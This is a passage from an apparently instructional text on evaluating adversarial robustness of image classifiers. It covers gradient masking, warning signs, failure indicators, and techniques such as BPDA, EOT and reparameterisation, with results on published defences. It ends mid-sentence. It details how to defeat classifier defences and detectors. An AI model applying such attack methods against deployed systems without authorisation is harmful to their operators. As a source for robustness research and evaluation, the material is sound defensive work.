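A defence may have high robust accuracy against standard attacks because it is strong or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, evaluators look for results that would be impossible, or very unlikely, if the attacks were working properly.

### Gradient masking

Some networks learn during training to mask their gradients, so that following the gradients does not lead to adversarial examples even though they exist. In other cases the defence's design causes the masking, and Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. The gradient may then be missing or wrong, random, or too small or too large to use, and each problem has its own remedy.

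The small linear classifier from the previous section illustrates masking. It decides by the margin $2a - b - 0.4$, and is correct on the input (0.5, 0.4) but wrong on (0.4, 0.5), which lies within the bound of 0.1. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds both numbers to the nearest 0.1. The classifier's answers on these two inputs don't change, so (0.4, 0.5) is still an adversarial example. But a tiny change to either number no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from the original input. A tester who ran only PGD would count (0.5, 0.4) as robust.

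### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small move helps. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image against the number of steps. If the loss does not mostly move in the intended direction, a smaller step size may help.

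A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, which can use the gradients as well. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image. There should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, and the evaluator should look into why the gradient attack failed on them. RobustBench's warning about Square Attack relies on the same reasoning. The comparison is less useful for randomised defences, against which the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did badly.

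An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed on every image, since it can turn one picture into another. If it fails on some images, the attack is too weak. This check also works with a large enough finite limit. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity changes of 0.2 already make most images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median l-2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so any claim of median robustness above 9 is false.

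If random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, that is a sign that the gradient attack is too weak. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the worst change within an l-infinity bound moves the margin 96 times as far as a typical random one. A working gradient attack therefore has a large advantage over random search. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random points on each of about a hundred images. The search starts far from the image and, after each success, accepts only smaller changes.

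A larger bound on the perturbation should raise an attack's success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the rate can't fall if the attack works, and a much larger bound should raise it a lot.

The rounding classifier shows four of these signs. PGD fails at every bound, including an unlimited one. About one in sixteen random points within the original bound causes an error, and an adversarial example made on the classifier without rounding also fools the one with rounding. But one-step and iterative attacks fail equally, so a tester who compared only those two would not notice that the attack is too weak.

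Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist.

### Accuracy curves and loss surfaces

One plot of accuracy against epsilon is enough for several of these checks. The curve should start at the clean accuracy, never rise, and reach zero once epsilon is large enough. A rise means that the attack did worse with a larger epsilon, which usually points to a bug or bad settings. A curve that levels off above zero suggests that the attack is stuck. For example, if accuracy falls to 60% at 4/255 and is still 60% at 64/255, where most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable, the attack has almost certainly failed.

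With PGD, the evaluator can run the attack once for each bound, or use binary search to find the smallest bound at which the attack succeeds on each image.

A loss-surface plot shows what the attack encounters around a single image. The evaluator chooses two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and calculates the loss at many points

$$x + \alpha\, d_1 + \beta\, d_2$$

for different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The result is a landscape with the loss as its height. A smooth slope means that gradient steps can make progress. On a flat surface they have no direction to follow, and on a jagged one the slope at a point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

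Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used such plots to find the cause of masking. The defence adds random noise and other random changes to several copies of the image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of the network. They pointed $d_1$ towards a known adversarial example and chose $d_2$ at random, at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they used the same random draw every time, so the randomness had caused the spikes. One substantial dip, where an attack could get stuck, remained. Averaging over many draws also gave a fairly smooth surface, with small spikes, so they concluded that an attack should average its gradients.

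A plot of the loss surface covers only two directions out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A jagged surface is good evidence of a problem, but a smooth one doesn't rule one out, because the problem may appear only in directions the plot doesn't cover.

### Indicators of attack failure

Plots need someone to interpret them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six measurements that a program can make, each with a suggested fix.

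| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | Use a differentiable stand-in for the faulty part (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, unsuccessful image | Return the best image found |
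| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the actual defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a bound | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the attack, because attacking the whole test set is pointless if the gradients are unusable. The evaluator checks the next three after the attack. If none of them is present and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unbounded attack on a few images.

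Silent success is a simple bookkeeping error in which an attack returns its last image even if an earlier one fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples.

They tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that their original evaluations were wrong.

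| Defence | Indicators in the original evaluation | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
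| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| One detector from a defence by Yu and colleagues | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

For comparison, they also used 100 steps of PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively, and no indicator triggered for either network.

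The indicators also detected failures of Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically. Against defensive distillation, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99%, while the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. Against Deep Neural Rejection, cross-entropy worked better, reducing accuracy to 2%, compared with 20% for DLR. That defence often gives all classes nearly the same score, which makes the denominator of the DLR formula extremely small. In both cases, the weaker attack also failed on some images when the perturbation size was unbounded.

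A result on six newer defences is harder to interpret. Unbounded Auto-PGD failed on two to five of the ten images for five RobustBench models, and on all ten for a sixth model. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The failures show that the attack gets stuck when it can move far from the image, but they don't show how far off the accuracy measured at 8/255 is.

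If no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can remove known kinds of fault but can't show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct way to test an attack is to use it where an adversarial example certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the defended network. For each test image, the evaluator follows these steps:

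1. Draw random points around the image. Most lie well inside the perturbation bound (inner points), and at least one lies exactly on it (a boundary point).
2. Run these points and the original image through every layer of the network except the last, and record the output.
3. Train a new last layer that assigns the original image and the inner points to class 0 and the boundary points to class 1. If it can't classify all of them correctly, skip the image. Rescale its scores to the same range as the original network's.
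4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier. Every boundary point is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the bound and has a different class from the original image.
5. Try roughly as many random points as the attack used queries, to check that the task is not too easy.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. An attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass, and should do much better than random search.

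The evaluator has to adjust the test's difficulty, adding inner points to make it harder or boundary points to make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack scores close to 1. If the attack doesn't score close to 1 on any version, or if random search does about as well, the attack fails the test.

If the defence includes a detector, the attack must pass two versions of the test. It has to find an adversarial example that the detector accepts in one version, and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

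Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Two of these had not been broken before. For one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images because the code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the figure to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. For the other, a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack did not account for the detector. A new attack that did so lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

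The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the class the network predicted instead of from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

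Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below 0.95. A successful attack with a low score is still valid, though a better one may exist. But if an attack finds few adversarial examples and scores low, its failure gives no reason to believe the robustness claim. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a mathematical proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof no longer supports it. A high score removes one objection to the evaluation but does not prove the claim. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same test to the original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which found the planted example in only 60% of cases.

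### Masking in TRADES

Adversarial training has the best record of any type of defence, but it can also mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular version that many later methods build on. TRADES trains the network to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

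Here $f(x)$ stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises changes in the output under attack, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Li and colleagues trained the same network several times on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these runs.

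| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who checked only clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD would choose the unstable network, although it is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. The unstable network's accuracy is more than 16 points lower under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, than under PGD.

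A run counted as unstable if this gap was at least 8 points. With $\beta = 1$, all 30 runs across three batch sizes were unstable. With $\beta = 3$, 10 of 10 runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, 7 of 10 at 256, and none at 512. With $\beta = 6$, only 1 of 30 runs was unstable. Lower learning rates also helped, and instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, affecting 1 of 18 runs at a batch size of 256. These results do not discredit every network trained with TRADES, but a developer has to check each one separately.

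To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the bound, judging by the gradient $g$ at the attack's final image $x^{(k)}$:

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^{(k)} - x,\; g \rangle$$

In the linear example without rounding, if the loss is the negative of the margin, FOSC is 0.15 after two steps of 0.025 and 0 after four, when PGD has reached the worst point. A high value means the attack has not converged. A value of zero does not prove that it has, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, as it does in the classifier with rounding.

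In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some epochs the network classified the attacked training images better than the clean ones. Li and colleagues think the network had learned to make the training attack fail instead of becoming robust. Some runs recovered without help. For the others, adding noise to the images in the first ten batches after FOSC passed a threshold reduced the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs.

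### Why human-looking gradients are not proof

Developers sometimes cite the appearance of a model's gradients as evidence that it is robust. Changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" usually produces a grainy version of the original, whereas with an adversarially trained network the image starts to look like a cat. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomised smoothing, another defence, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. They suggested that the effect may be a general property of robust classifiers.

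A classifier can have this property without being robust, even if every robust classifier has it. There is some evidence, though, that training a network to have the property makes it more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks on unaltered images only, adding a penalty when the gradient for a class did not point towards something that looked like that class. These networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones. Adding the same penalty to adversarial training also improved robustness, by up to about 5%.

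Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows that interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness. An unbounded attack on this defence that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces cat-like features, which had made the defence look convincing. But Zhang and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at the usual bound of 8/255. Large changes to a blank image show little about how the classifier behaves within 8/255 of a photograph. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and low robustness under adaptive attacks.

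## Recovering a usable gradient

If the warning signs suggest gradient masking, the tester has to find what is blocking the gradient and work around it. A well-known early case is defensive distillation, a training method that its developers published in 2015 and two other researchers broke in 2016.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that large gradients make adversarial examples easy to find, because a small change to the image then has a large effect on the output. They therefore set out to make the gradients smaller. Their method changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the scores into probabilities, by adding a constant $T$ called the temperature:

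$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

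The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed why the attacks were failing. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When the temperature is then set to 1, the scores stay large but are no longer divided by 100. The absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. As in the earlier comparison of losses, these large scores leave the decision unchanged but make the gradient round to zero.

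The attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax. With that and two smaller changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded for 86% on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner admit this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

An attack that used the scores without the softmax avoided the rounding problem but still failed, because it gave equal weight to all changes in the scores. If the score of a very unlikely class rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, but the attack penalised the rise heavily and might reject a useful pixel because of it. Distillation magnified these irrelevant differences.

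In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image in both datasets. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average l-2 change needed for a random target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Their temperature experiment is more convincing. In the original tests, raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Under the new l-2 attack, the temperature had practically no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed, so a higher temperature had made the old attacks fail more often without making the network more robust.

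The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$, and they did not know why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that attacks much simpler than theirs can also get past distillation.

Two of the developers of defensive distillation replied in May 2017 with *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017). They accepted that attackers could evade the method and named gradient masking as one cause. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, black-box attacks on the variant did about as well as white-box attacks, which they took as a sign that it was less prone to masking. They called their evaluation preliminary, and one of their own attacks still succeeded at some settings.

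### Three causes of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues later sorted obfuscated gradients by cause and gave a remedy for each.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or its calculations are numerically unstable. Distillation fits best here, because its gradients disappeared through rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
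- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long calculations, such as a filter that repeatedly feeds its output back into a network. The gradient of the whole calculation is a product of the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000 times. The remedy is reparameterisation, which means searching over a different set of variables.

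Some developers obstruct the gradient on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues describe k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020 that keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the output for nearby images.

### BPDA: a stand-in on the backward pass

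A neural network computes its output by passing the image forwards through its layers. Backpropagation then computes the gradient by multiplying the layers' derivatives, working backwards from the output. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the real defence on the forward pass and replaces its faulty derivative with an approximation on the backward pass.

Suppose a preprocessor $g$ alters the image before it reaches the classifier $f$. By the chain rule,

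$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. If $g$ rounds its input, $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But most preprocessors have to leave the image nearly unchanged, or the classifier would no longer recognise it. Since $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can replace $J_g$ with the derivative of the identity function, which returns its input unaltered:

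$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker simply calculates the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image and applies it to the original.

For example, the small linear classifier with margin $2a - b - 0.4$ and inputs rounded to the nearest 0.1 is correct at (0.5, 0.4). The true gradient through the rounding is zero there, so the attacker uses the classifier's own gradient at the rounded point, (2, −1), and lowers $a$ and raises $b$. Changing each by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the decision flips.

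The method also works with smaller steps. A step of 0.03 leads to (0.47, 0.43), which rounds back to (0.5, 0.4), so the output doesn't change. The stand-in gradient is still (2, −1), and a second step leads to (0.44, 0.46). This rounds to (0.4, 0.5), which the classifier gets wrong. Without rounding, the margin at (0.44, 0.46) would be 0.02 and the classifier would still be correct, so rounding has made it slightly easier to fool here. An attacker who left the rounding out of the forward pass would miss this adversarial example.

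Athalye and colleagues found the same problem with real defences. Using the stand-in on both passes, rather than only on the backward pass, was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

The general form of BPDA works for a faulty layer anywhere in the network. The attacker chooses a differentiable function that behaves roughly like the layer $f^i$ and uses its derivative on the backward pass. For example, thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ ones and zeros, where entry $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity is no use here, because one number has become ten. Athalye and colleagues instead used

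$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

which rises gradually once $x$ passes level $k$, where the real entry jumps from 0 to 1.

BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step follows a slightly wrong direction. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that many attacks perform worse with BPDA unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

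### EOT: averaging over random draws

If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, an attacker who uses one draw learns how to fool the classifier under that draw, but the next draw will be different. EOT therefore aims at the average result:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

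The attacker draws $n$ transformations, calculates a gradient for each, and takes the average. In practice, $f$ is usually replaced by the loss.

The gain from averaging follows from a basic rule of statistics. If one entry of the gradient varies between draws with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its variance is $\sigma^2$. The variance of an average over $n$ independent draws is $\sigma^2/n$, so its typical error is

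$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the error in an averaged gradient takes four times as many random draws of the defence. PGD under an l-infinity bound uses only the sign of each pixel's slope, so the average needs to be accurate enough to get the sign right. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. One draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, an average of 10 draws about 15% of the time, and an average of 100 draws about once in 2,000 times. The attacker doesn't need a perfect average at every step, since errors from fresh draws partly cancel out over many steps.

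EOT began as a way to make adversarial objects that work from many angles. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated changes in camera position, lighting and other conditions as random transformations. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. For the 3D objects, they took an average across 40 views at each step. Computing new views took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next.

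Fresh draws matter because an attack can otherwise adapt to the particular transformations it has seen. Xie and colleagues tested their defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image, against an attack on a small fixed set of patterns. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT avoided this computational problem by sampling from the full range of patterns, and broke the defence.

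### Scoring a randomised defence

A randomised defence can give different answers for the same image on different runs, so the tester has to run each finished adversarial example through it many times, using random draws that the attack has not used. The simplest score is the average share of correct answers over all images and draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used 1,000 draws for each adversarial example in their tests on two-dimensional images, and found that the classifier chose the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time on average.

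In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter rule for some defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. This rule strongly favours the defence, because an image that fools the classifier on 90% of runs passes only 35% of the time, and one that fools it on half of all runs almost never passes. If a defence still fails under this rule, the failure can't be attributed to random variation between runs.

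The opposite rule, under which one error in ten runs is enough to count as a successful attack, would favour the attacker too much. A classifier that gets a clean image wrong on 10% of runs will make at least one mistake in ten runs 65% of the time. The tester should therefore use the same rule for clean and altered images. If the defence averages several runs for each answer, the tester has to do the same and count the averaged answer as one result.

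### Reparameterisation: a change of variable

Some defences use a preprocessor $g$ that searches for a clean-looking image close to the input. Its gradient may be unusable because the search takes many steps. In that case, the attacker can look for adversarial examples only among images that the preprocessor leaves alone. This requires a differentiable function $h$ that produces such images:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z$$

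The defended classifier's output is then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The attacker changes $z$ instead of the image and never has to differentiate through $g$.

Suppose the preprocessor for the linear classifier runs a long search for the nearest point on the line $a + b = 0.9$. Every point on that line has the form $h(z) = (z,\, 0.9 - z)$, and the preprocessor leaves it unchanged. The margin becomes

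$$2z - (0.9 - z) - 0.4 = 3z - 1.3$$

At $z = 0.5$, the input is the original (0.5, 0.4) and the margin is 0.2. The margin's slope in $z$ is 3, so the attacker lowers $z$. At $z = 0.4$, the input is (0.4, 0.5) and the margin is −0.1.

The method works only if the attacker can find such a function $h$ and some of the images $h$ produces are both misclassified and within the perturbation bound. The preprocessor must also leave those images unchanged.

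Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, failed to meet this last condition. The defence uses a generator, a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. For each input, it searches for the closest picture the generator can produce and classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues searched for a $z$ that makes

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. They found a suitable picture for every image, with an average change about 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these pictures unchanged and misclassify them all. The real version uses an imperfect search that moves them to other pictures, so the attack did not work. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA, which succeeded for 45% of images. They therefore reported an accuracy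 of 55%, and gave the 0% result only as evidence against the idea behind the defence.

### The ICLR 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They included all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and excluded two that had proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Because they included every paper that met a fixed rule, their result is more informative than if they had picked defences that looked easy to break.

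Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The study circumvented six of them completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data and bound | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet, l-2 bound | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
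| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, l-2 bound | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

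The bounds of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 0.015 are l-infinity bounds. The figures for thermometer encoding and input transformations are for each defence alone, although their developers also proposed combining them with adversarial training.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the developers' attack, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding did better. The developers had trained the network on examples from their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

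Breaking the input transformations of Guo and colleagues took several methods. EOT was enough for random cropping and rescaling. BPDA with the identity worked for JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. Two more elaborate transformations, which rebuild parts of the image, were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. Accuracy fell from over 60% for the strongest versions to 0%.

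PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses an image model to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Its developers had dismissed an attack on the complete defence because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems and lowered accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. BPDA therefore fully or partly broke both defences with vanishing or exploding gradients, while reparameterisation alone broke neither. Longer purification chains make this kind of attack harder.

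Ma and colleagues detect adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. They tried to attack their own detector by including this measure in the loss, but failed. The set of nearest neighbours changes as the attack changes the image, so the gradient for the current neighbours points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

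Adversarial training held up because it does not obstruct the gradient. The defended classifier is an ordinary network that gives the same answer each time, and PGD can follow its gradients. The attacks found adversarial examples for about half of the images, as the defence's developers had already reported. The developers had also run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to use on ImageNet and that training against l-infinity changes gave only limited protection against other kinds of change.

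Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier network. Its claimed accuracy held up when checked because its developers had used a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training achieved over 70% at the same bound.

### Replies and a correction

In a conference talk about the study, Carlini (2018) said that the team had first reproduced each paper's original results and had shown its new results to the defences' developers. He also said that the team might have made mistakes, and pointed to the public code. The study includes some of the developers' responses. Guo and colleagues' defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how it rebuilds the image, which is a weaker threat model than the study used. Ma and colleagues stressed that they had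 not intended their measure as a defence.

It had made one. Guneet Dhillon, who had helped develop stochastic activation pruning (SAP), and Carlini published a correction together in October 2020. SAP randomly sets some values in each layer to zero. It makes $r$ random draws, in which larger values are more likely to come up, and keeps every value that comes up at least once. If value $j$ has probability $p_j$ in each draw, its chance of survival is

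$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

SAP's developers set $r$ to the number of values in the layer and averaged the output over several runs. Carlini left out the averaging when he rebuilt the defence, so he had to double $r$ to reach the published clean accuracy of about 83%. In a large layer where all values are equal, doubling $r$ raises the share of values that survive from about 63% to 86%, so the rebuilt defence was much less random than the original.

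Dhillon and Carlini corrected the code and averaged over 100 runs. The 2018 attack, which had used expectation over transformation (EOT) with ten draws per step, no longer worked against stochastic activation pruning (SAP), and SAP's accuracy stayed at the level its developers had claimed. Even with more than 10,000 steps, the attack reached its target class less than half the time.

Adversarial examples made on the same network without stochastic activation pruning (SAP) reached the target class 70% of the time. This suggested that SAP was masking the gradient and that the undefended network's gradient was still useful. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This lowered SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

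The study was therefore right about SAP, but for more than two years its evidence was an attack that did not work against the real defence. SAP is random, yet EOT was not enough to break it, so the cause of the problem doesn't always determine the remedy. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different $r$ should have revealed the mistake at the start. They found it only because both teams had published their code.

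## Choosing what to attack and what to optimise

An attacker with a usable gradient can raise or lower almost any quantity that depends on the image, but still has to choose which one. Any standard loss will usually work against an ordinary classifier, but if a defence has several parts, a badly chosen loss can make the attack fail even when every gradient is correct. The problem is clearest with detectors, because the attacker has to fool the classifier and avoid detection with the same small change to the image.

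### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

A detector $g$ gives each image a score, and the system refuses to classify any image that scores above a threshold $\tau$. An adversarial example against the whole system has to satisfy

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad g(x') \le \tau, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The developer chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean images the system rejects.

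Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. They considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developer trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training images. This attacker trains a copy on other images, attacks the copy, and hopes that the results also fool the original.

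The limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds, because otherwise its result is already clear.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which takes its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

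For the perfect-knowledge attacker, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_F$ stands for the scores of the $N$ ordinary classes and $Z_D$ for the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image, then

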